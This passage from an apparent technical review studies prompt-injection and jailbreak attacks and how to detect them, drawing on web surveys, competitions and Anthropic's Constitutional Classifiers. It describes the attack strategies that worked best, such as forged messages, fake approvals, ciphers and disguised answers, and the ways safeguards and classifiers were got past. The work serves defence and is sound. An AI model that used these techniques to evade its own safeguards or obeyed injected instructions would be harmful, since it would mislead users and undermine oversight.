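- ‖*Γ*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the amounts. It penalises recipes that use a lot of primitives.
- *α* is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. A larger *α* gives shorter recipes but less accurate ones.

The limit on column length prevents the method from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, doubling every primitive and halving every amount would leave *DΓ* unchanged but halve the penalty, and repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

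The penalty produces short recipes because it removes primitives that have little similarity to the explanation, as the case of a single primitive of length 1 shows. Let *c* be the similarity between the primitive and the explanation, measured by the dot product of their vectors. The best amount of the primitive is *c* − *α* if *c* is greater than *α*, and zero if *c* is between −*α* and *α*. With *α* = 0.2, a primitive with similarity 0.6 gets an amount of 0.4, and one with similarity 0.15 gets an amount of zero.

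To test a new attack, He and colleagues keep *D* fixed and find the best recipe for the new explanation. Numerical fit alone can mislead, because even a completely new strategy may get a recipe of loosely related primitives. They therefore show the attack and its main primitives to a language model, which rates from 1 to 5 how completely the primitives explain the attack. This "explainability score" comes from Dabas and colleagues.

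In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, skills in the later attacks needed an average of only five to seven primitives each. The explainability score rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. The researchers take this as evidence that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

Even with an average this high, some skills could have low scores. If 85% of skills scored 5 and the other 15% scored 1, the average would be 4.4. The spread matters more to a defender than the average, because a detector trained on the dictionary would be most likely to miss the unexplained skills.

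### Training on combinations of skills

Dabas and colleagues also used the dictionary to train models, with a method called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training. It rewrites a harmful request using several primitives at once and trains the model to resist the rewritten request. One example combines a request for executable code with a story that appeals to authority.

After training, two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, gave less harmful answers to attacks absent from the training data, including jailbreaks spread over several turns, and still rarely refused harmless requests. On most families of attack, the trained open-weight model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini, which refused harmless requests about as often. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data alone did not. Training on combinations of more skills also helped against more complex attacks.

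These models are now old, and the experiment did not involve a separate detector. The difference matters because a model that learns to resist jailbreaks can learn to recognise the harmful request under the disguise. The hiring assistant's detector would often lack that clue, since "rank this candidate first" is harmless when it comes from the recruiter. The same training data might still help a detector, but the results do not show how much. (He and colleagues use a similar dictionary to push an automated attacker towards strategies it has not tried.)

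### Do published attacks resemble real ones?

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that older jailbreaks come back retuned or combined into stronger variants. Researchers build on one another's work, and those who want to beat last year's attack on the same benchmark have good reason to start from it. Published jailbreaks could therefore look like recombinations even if other people were inventing new strategies.

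The date split does little to rule this out. The last papers are from November 2024, so the test covers at most three and a half months after the cutoff. Some of the later attacks were probably in development when the earlier ones appeared. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 would be a much harder test for the same dictionary.

Attacks from outside academia look different from academic ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers to disguise the text. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in 69% of attacks from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant, but in only 5% of benchmark templates.

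However, ciphers and other forms of obfuscation are old strategies. These differences show that published attacks are a poor guide to how often attackers use each strategy, but not that attackers outside academia use strategies missing from the papers. People outside academia also combine known techniques. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed, most conversations contained more than one technique. The researchers were labelling known techniques, though, so their labels would be better for finding combinations than for finding new techniques.

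Attacks on ordinary software give a rough comparison, because those attackers have no academic reason to copy. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, reports that 25% of the previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that 17 of 41 such flaws in 2022 were variants of known ones. Reuse is common, but most of the flaws in both years were not close variants. "Variant" is a much stricter term here than "recombination of skills", so these figures do not directly test the hypothesis.

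### Can a language model judge what is new?

In this method, language models describe the primitives and judge whether they explain a new attack. A vague description such as "creates a context in which the request seems acceptable" would fit many jailbreaks, so the models could wrongly judge that known primitives explain a novel attack.

A judge of this type can give low scores, which is somewhat reassuring. He and colleagues built a dictionary from one automated attacker's output against a small model, and it scored only about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when tested on a different kind of attack. The scores from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* would be a little over 0.8 on that scale. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their judge against human ratings.

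The evidence on related tasks is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models were unreliable judges of harmful answers when the attacks changed, although judging harm is a different task from judging an explanation. Damianakis and Psounis had better results using a model to label attack techniques. On 300 attacks, the model's labels closely matched those a human assigned without seeing them, with an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1. But the human was the paper's first author, who knew the categories well, and the model chose from a fixed list. Recognising a known technique is probably easier than noticing one that isn't on the list.

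A good check would be to have both people and the model rate how well each later attack is explained by its best-matching primitives and by plausible but wrong ones, mixed together. If the wrong primitives also scored above 4, the plateau at 4.3 to 4.4 would be very weak evidence that the best-matching primitives explain the attacks.

### Explaining an attack is not predicting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* falls between prediction and accommodation. The researchers built its dictionary from earlier attacks, which is a strength, but they could find the combination of dictionary entries that makes up each later skill only after seeing that skill.

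There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, even before choosing the amounts, so a good fit is easier to find than it may seem. A recipe can therefore fit a later attack without predicting it. The training data of any language model trained after August 2024 might also have included text about the later attacks, which could have influenced how the model described the primitives.

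A real prediction would be a ranked list of the combinations that attackers are most likely to try next, which could be checked by counting how many appear. Making such a list would be hard even for small combinations, since 397 primitives make 78,606 pairs and more than 10 million triples. Timm and colleagues started with only 67 techniques and still had over 100 million possible variants after ruling out many combinations.

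However, defenders may not need to predict the exact combination of skills in a new attack. If a detector learns to recognise each skill in many different combinations, it might catch a combination that was missing from its training data. The training results from Dabas and colleagues are therefore better evidence for anticipation than the explainability scores, because the trained models had to resist new attacks without anyone first identifying the skills those attacks combined.

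Timm and colleagues show that recombining known techniques can still break a model's safeguards. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of serious misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts choosing combinations found many more, but mostly exploited the same weak points. This overlap is not very surprising, because the experts and the random search drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither could have found a new one.

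The same tests found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking these models reliably may require a better combination, an attack tuned against the live model (which the tests excluded), or a new strategy. This suggests a problem with using past attacks to predict future ones. The attacks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* come from a time when old skills still worked on many models, so attackers had little reason to invent new ones. They will have more reason to do so as defenders get better at stopping recombinations.

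## What attackers have been observed to do

Defenders can base their guesses about future attacks on past ones. The evidence comes from searches for attacks in the wild, public competitions, and reports of incidents and criminal markets, none of which provides a representative sample.

| Source | What it records | What it over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the wild | Text that matches known attack phrases | Blunt, copied and long-lasting attacks on public pages |
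| Public competitions | Volunteers' attempts at set tasks | Skilled, persistent attackers with instant feedback |
| Incident and criminal-market reports | Attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish, and tools that sellers advertise | Striking or costly attacks, and sellers' exaggerations |

### Attacks on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published the most complete count of prompt injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections. Many of the other matches were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. In the crawl, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about one in 124,000.

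Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections in the crawl themselves, and many were defending their content against AI systems that collect it. Some injections in the full collection had more than one aim:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
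| Promote a product, source, business or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Another 2,632 had no clear purpose. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections, although another 144 appeared only once each. This is good evidence that attackers copy one another, but the search method exaggerates how alike their attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task, which is unsurprising because many of the search phrases were commands to do that. The same search would have missed most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés, because that text gave no instructions.

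Few of these injections work. The researchers took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages they came from, giving them each page in four formats. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 trials. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text, and was 0.6% for closed-source models. It might be higher or lower for an agent with tools and a different task.

Google ran a similar search on monthly crawls of 2–3 billion pages, mostly static and in English, and published the results in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place, and had people review what remained. The injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most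 of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be thousands of pages or only a few.

The security company Forcepoint interpreted similar evidence differently, concluding that templates shared across several sites suggest organised tooling. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* examined ten cases that the company found by searching for four common phrases. Two aimed to make an AI agent pay or donate money, one to delete files and one to steal a secret key. Others tried to redirect visitors, promote a site's author or make the AI refuse to answer.

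Copying from public examples would explain the shared templates equally well. The page containing the request for a secret key also contained an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking exercise, so the page may have been a puzzle. Ten selected cases can show that someone has tried an attack, but not how common it is or who is behind it.

A scam advertisement is better evidence of a determined attacker. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it in December 2025 and describes it in *Fooling AI Agents*. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The attacker hid some in invisible or encoded text, repeated the command in several languages, and had the page assemble some of the text only after loading. The attacker combined known techniques, as the Adversarial Déjà Vu hypothesis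 would predict. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad reviewer.

The proportions in these collections differ too much to copy into a training set. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were visible. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of their 15,387 injections as visible, though some of the others had disappeared before the team checked.

### Attacks in email and other incidents

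Web crawls do not include private email, a more natural route for fraud. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, which many security tools cannot inspect. If the recipient ignored the message, a hidden instruction could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent.

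This attacker was more sophisticated than most on the web. The sender and recipient addresses were identical, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. The attacker hid the text in a less original way. Barracuda often sees attackers use page comments, invisible styling, encoded text and zero-width characters, most of which also appear in the web collections.

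Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The company's other examples include an invoice email meant to add a false change of payment details to an AI summary, and a résumé with a hidden request for a score of ten out of ten.

Email attackers often revive old tricks. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that used one such trick, padding a message with harmless text that the filter scans but the recipient cannot see. These attacks evade a filter and are not prompt injection, but an attacker who already hides text this way would only need to replace it with instructions to an LLM to attempt prompt injection.

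Reports of serious incidents can also mislead readers about how often attacks happen. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, let a single email make the assistant leak confidential data without the victim clicking anything. The flaw shows what an attacker could achieve, but its existence is not evidence that criminals used it. Advertisements on criminal markets can mislead too, because sellers may offer attacks that do not work. Records of purchases and repeat customers would be more useful to a defender.

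### What people try in competitions

Competitions record failed attempts as well as successes, which searches for attacks in the wild rarely can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest competition on indirect injection, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

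Each scenario let the contestant write part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For example, one scenario required the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the evidence about strategies is now more useful than the ranking of models. Contestants kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate and showed no sign of running out of attacks.

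Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that how a model identifies the source of text depends heavily on the text's style. Telling the model to suspend its critical judgement came next at 4.1%, followed by promises of reward or threats of punishment at 4.0%. These differences are small, and an average attempt used about four strategies, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of any one strategy.

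The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to see which transferred. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The strategies that transferred best, each at around 30%, were supplying a ready-made harmful tool command, imitating the special syntax that separates parts of the input, and forging earlier messages in the conversation. A defender who collects attacks only against an easy target would therefore miss many of the most important ones.

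Some attacks worked almost unchanged across many scenarios and models. The largest such group contained 63 attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. All 63 came from one contestant, so their number is evidence that the template is reusable, but it isn't evidence that many attackers would think of it.

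Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, collects a narrower kind of attack. Players try to make a model reveal a secret password despite its defences. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, collected 279,000 attacks from the game. They also proposed D-SEC, a way of judging a defence by its effects on both attackers and ordinary users. It follows whole sessions, because attackers learn from earlier replies, and combines the two effects in one score:

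score = (1 − *λ*) × (security against attackers) + *λ* × (usefulness to ordinary users).

The developer chooses *λ*, between 0 and 1, to reflect how much usefulness matters. The researchers found that defences built into the model, such as a stricter system prompt, can make its answers less useful even when they block nothing. A false alarm rate would not show this harm. A separate detector that only labels text avoids the harm, but each honest résumé that the application blocks would still count against it under D-SEC. The attacks are less relevant to hiring, since an applicant has little reason to want a password.

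### Which winning attacks carry over

AI agents wrote the attacks in the AgentBeats Security Arena, described in Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*. Each of the 22 teams built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running on the same small open-weight model. The attacker could see the whole history of a battle and adapt each round, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The final phase used 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

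The organisers sorted 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters by how they persuaded the defender. Four clusters, with 46% of the wins, worked across several scenarios and together covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. One was false pre-approval, in which the attacker invents a memo or approval code. It worked on an agent that approved expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. Each of the other six clusters was concentrated in a single scenario, so training only on the general strategies would leave a large gap in the detector's coverage.

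The teams' results also favour general strategies. When the scenarios changed, one team's attacker, which classified the scenario and then chose a specialised method, fell at least 13 places, while another team's, which chose from a general list of persuasive methods, rose at least 13. Two teams are too few to settle the matter, but a detector trained only on attacks tailored to known tasks may also do worse when the tasks change.

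Lambda also describes a battle in which an attacker tried to get a defender to accept a weak academic paper. Polite argument failed, and so did claiming without explanation that the criteria had changed. The attacker won in the tenth round by giving a plausible reason for the change and attributing it to a suitable authority. Most injections on the web resemble the failed attempts. Their writers rarely learn whether an AI system obeyed, so they have little chance to improve. If they start getting feedback, a reasonable guess is that they will add plausible pretexts too.

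Such attacks could be hard to detect. About 15% of the winning attacks were under roughly 100 characters, and many read like ordinary questions. Around 9% had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes because of a single word. A detector that learned to flag short questions would catch some of these attacks but raise an unacceptable number of false alarms.

### Do contestants stand in for criminals?

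Contestants show which attacks are possible, but they are a poor guide to which are common. They can make hundreds of attempts for free and without legal risk, and the organisers choose their goals. Criminals have to find a victim, get paid and avoid being caught. Google expects them to weigh costs against benefits, which favours cheap attacks that work on many targets over ingenious attacks on one.

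Arena contestants also knew more than most criminals would, because they could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

The gap between contestants and criminals could narrow as criminals automate their work. The AgentBeats attackers were already programs that could revise an attack after each failure, and criminals could run similar ones against a copy of a commercial product. The best way to test how well contestants represent criminals would be to compare when each strategy first appeared in a competition with when it was first used in a real attack. If strategies regularly appear in competitions before real attacks, competitions give defenders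 early warning. Google found few attacks that used the 2025 data-theft methods, which suggests a delay of at least several months, unless attackers were already using them where Google could not look.

### Attacks that nobody counted

All the figures on real-world attacks omit those that nobody detected. If a search method finds a larger share of some attack types than of others, the published proportions are wrong even when every reported case is genuine.

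Suppose 1,000 résumés contain hidden text, of which 900 list skills and 100 give instructions. A phrase search might find 80 of the instructions and none of the skill lists. A developer who trains a detector on those 80 and tests it on more attacks found by the same search will get a good result, but the detector may still miss the skill lists, which make up 90% of the attacks.

Searching more pages does not fix this. Comparing two searches for similar phrases does not fix it either, because they tend to miss the same attacks. One page that demanded a $5,000 payment appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's collections, which confirms that the page exists but does not show how many others both companies missed. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a website could also show its injection only to AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a clean page.

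A random sample reviewed by people would give a better estimate. This is impractical on the public web, where reviewers could expect to find only about eight pages of the kind that Khodayari and colleagues counted in a million random pages. It is much more feasible for résumés, since at the rate in the hireEZ data, 5,000 résumés would contain about 50 with hidden text. Reviewers could also look for tricks that no existing detector recognises, though they would still miss attacks that look like honest writing.

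### From evidence to an attacker profile

An attacker profile turns this evidence into a description of someone the application is likely to face. It records the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and number of tries. The Arena's rules specify much of this for its contestants, and a developer can do the same for a real application. For the hiring assistant, the most likely attacker is an applicant who wants an interview:

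| Field | The dishonest applicant | What to include in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A better score or an interview | False qualifications as well as commands |
| Access | Their own résumé, emails and portfolio page | Text hidden in each of these |
| Knowledge | The job advert and public templates, but not the model or detector | Copied wording, adapted to the job |
| Budget | A few hours and little money | Mostly simple attacks |
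| Number of tries | One per vacancy, with almost no feedback | Few attacks tuned to a particular detector |

The entries for the applicant's goal and access are well supported. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that promoted job candidates, Unit 42 found one on a personal website, and Barracuda describes another in a résumé. The entries for budget and number of tries are inferences from the applicant's situation, and both would be wrong if a paid service tested résumés against popular hiring products.

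The developer must then decide how many examples of each type to write. To match the hireEZ data, at least 900 of every 1,000 examples would be skill lists or invented jobs, and fewer than 100 would be commands. But the developer may want a larger share of commands than in the data, because a command can make the assistant send an email, whereas a false skill can only distort a judgement. Ranking threats by likelihood and harm requires a separate method. The training set also needs honest résumés with similar features, to limit false alarms.

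The developer can check this profile against next year's résumés, where most attacks should be copied tricks with few signs of tuning to the model. If reviewers find many carefully tailored attacks instead, the profile is out of date.

A thief who wants other candidates' files needs a separate profile. The thief can also submit a résumé, but might buy access to the same hiring product and practise on it. If each try has a probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the Arena's lowest success rate, 0.5%, 139 tries would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and 585 tries, the average per Arena contestant, would give about a 95% chance. Real tries are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from failures and an unskilled one may repeat the same mistake.

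Data theft accounted for only 13 of the 15,387 injections on the web, so a training set in proportion to those counts would contain almost no examples of it. The developer would have to take examples from competitions or generate them.

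## Generating training attacks from written rules

A developer with few real attacks to copy can write down what the detector should stop and have a language model produce training examples. The most thoroughly tested case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), guards against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

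The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. An attack that works only occasionally is of little use to a novice making a weapon, because the process takes many steps and the novice cannot check each answer. The researchers first tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but the resistance did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code, and they then turned to separate detectors.

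### From rules to a training set

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, are lists of topics in ordinary language. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list, which is longer, includes harmless chemistry, such as how soap works, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. It even includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an identity card, because this detector is meant to stop only chemical weapons.

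The researchers turned the lists into training data in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests across the topics on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests.
3. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
4. An automated process varies the examples while keeping their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the developer's instructions, and applies known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
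5. The researchers add a pool of ordinary benign requests and answers, which they got from contractors instead of from users' conversations.

Using a helpful-only model matters because an ordinary model asked for "unsafe" examples follows its own training about what is unsafe, which may differ from the developer's policy (*Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, 2026). Many of its examples are also harmless, and a model trained on them learns to refuse too much.

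The permitted list reduces false alarms and also improves detection. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers without the data from that list, keeping only the contractors' benign examples. Adding the data back raised robustness by more than 40%, probably because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms under a limit. If a classifier gives harmless chemistry questions low scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

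Later projects have refined this method. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models to write pairs of examples, each with a risky text and a benign one that shares its surface features. For the hiring assistant, a pair might be a résumé with a hidden instruction and a security engineer's résumé that describes such instructions. *BARRED* (2026) needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples, and has models debate whether each generated label is right. Classifiers with 3 billion parameters trained on its data matched or beat much larger models on four tasks.

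Generated text can still differ from what real users and attackers write. *Fence* (2026) addresses this by pairing the generator with a second model whose task is to distinguish generated text from real data. This method requires some real data, which a new application may lack.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic's first-generation system has two detectors. The input classifier, which reads the request, learns to flag forbidden topics. It also learns to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private code, whatever the subject, because a coded answer could get past the second detector, which reads the model's answer.

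The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the application stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users see the answer word by word, so a classifier that waited for the end would either delay the whole answer or act after the user had seen the harmful text.

To train it, the researchers label each complete answer *y* = 1 if it is harmful and *y* = 0 if it is not. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*, training minimises

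*λL*ₜₑₓₜ + Σₜ *L*(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where *L*(*y*, *p*) is −log *p* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The sum penalises confident mistakes at every token. *L*ₜₑₓₜ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers keep to regularise the training, and *λ* sets its weight.

An application cannot take back a decision to stop, so one high score matters as much as many. By the end of training, *p*ₜ is therefore the highest score so far instead of the current one. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because only one token then affects what the classifier learns. The researchers shifted gradually from the current score to the highest score over the first three-quarters of training.

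They also checked whether the classifier stops answers soon enough. They took the answers to 10,000 attack attempts and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. A model judged that 117 of the shortened answers, about 1.2% of the attempts, already contained harmful information.

### What the rules anticipate

The rules specify what attackers want but not how they will ask for it. An attacker might request a forbidden synthesis in Portuguese, through an invented persona or across several messages, but a useful answer must still contain the synthesis. An output classifier that recognises the synthesis can catch an attack even if the developer did not anticipate its strategy. It would probably miss attacks with a new goal, such as making a kind of weapon the rules don't cover.

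The input classifier depends more on the researchers anticipating how attackers will disguise their requests, so they varied the training requests heavily. To test unfamiliar disguises, they set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques and transformations missing from the training data. The output classifier did better on these than on attacks with familiar disguises.

Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the disguises were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced were not necessarily new to the output classifier, which is how the design is supposed to work. Second, the unfamiliar attacks tended to damage the model's answers, and the damaged answers may have looked more suspicious. The second reason is less encouraging, because a better attack would leave the answer intact.

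The input classifier also helped. In another comparison, which used a sample of prompts from human red-teamers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The researchers added the input classifier first, so the output classifier might have stopped many of the same attacks by itself.

This design is vulnerable to attackers who disguise the answer as well as the request. If they get the model to replace dangerous words with innocent ones, the output classifier may not recognise the content. The defence then depends on the input classifier detecting the instruction to substitute words, so the developer must again anticipate disguises.

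### Three tests of the first generation

| Test | What it tested | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | An improved version for chemical weapons | 10,000 generated attacks | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | A guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

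In the bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. None of the 113 reported attempts succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. The best attempts mostly exploited the grading. Some requested such long answers that length alone earned points, and others reworded the question until it was nearly harmless.

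The prototype's refusal rate seriously weakens this evidence. The prototype blocked almost half of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for any company to sell, and a detector that strict will stop many attacks even if it is bad at telling them apart from ordinary requests.

The improved version was much more practical. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to computing costs. In the automated test, it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone.

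However, this was a static test, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, so the result may slightly overstate how well the classifiers detect attacks. The classifiers added few refusals on average, but many more for specialists. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness.

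The public challenge asked for answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Nearly 14,000 people tried the challenge, and the 339 counted as participants are those who passed at least one level.

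The most successful strategies were ciphers, role-play, innocent substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. None of these was new, and the input classifier's prompt already included warnings about the first three. Anticipating a strategy in general terms evidently does not ensure that a detector will recognise every version of it.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could get each answer graded automatically, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

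### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that the first generation handled badly in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a request among harmless-looking pieces, such as parts of a computer program, and has the model put it back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example with metaphors that make sense only to someone who has read the request.

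These disguises also make the model less capable. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

The researchers' main remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. They found that their existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. The improvement therefore came from giving the detector more text, without adding anticipated attacks to its training set.

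An exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers next put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screens everything and passes on about 10% of traffic, which means that its false alarms cost computing time but do not cause refusals. The final system replaces this first stage with a linear probe, which computes a score from the guarded model's own internal activations at almost no cost. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their raw scores:

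*z* = 0.55 *z*₍probe₎ + 0.45 *z*₍classifier₎.

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers raises a difficulty. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Since the labels apply to whole answers, an ordinary loss pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens to get *z̄*ₜ, then multiplied the loss at each token by the weight

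*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*).

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty. The number *τ*, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

They had red-teamers attack each design and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

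| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's compute overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the first generation's 2025 figure. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that baseline is about a third.

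The evidence on robustness is promising but rests on small numbers. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. At the older design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. But the guarded models differed between tests, and the researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards.

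Bounty programmes can miss universal jailbreaks. No participant in the programme found one for the cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of programme, so it may also have a universal jailbreak that participants missed.

Some failures are unrelated to training data. During the first bounty, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

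### Starting from a grid of goals and framings

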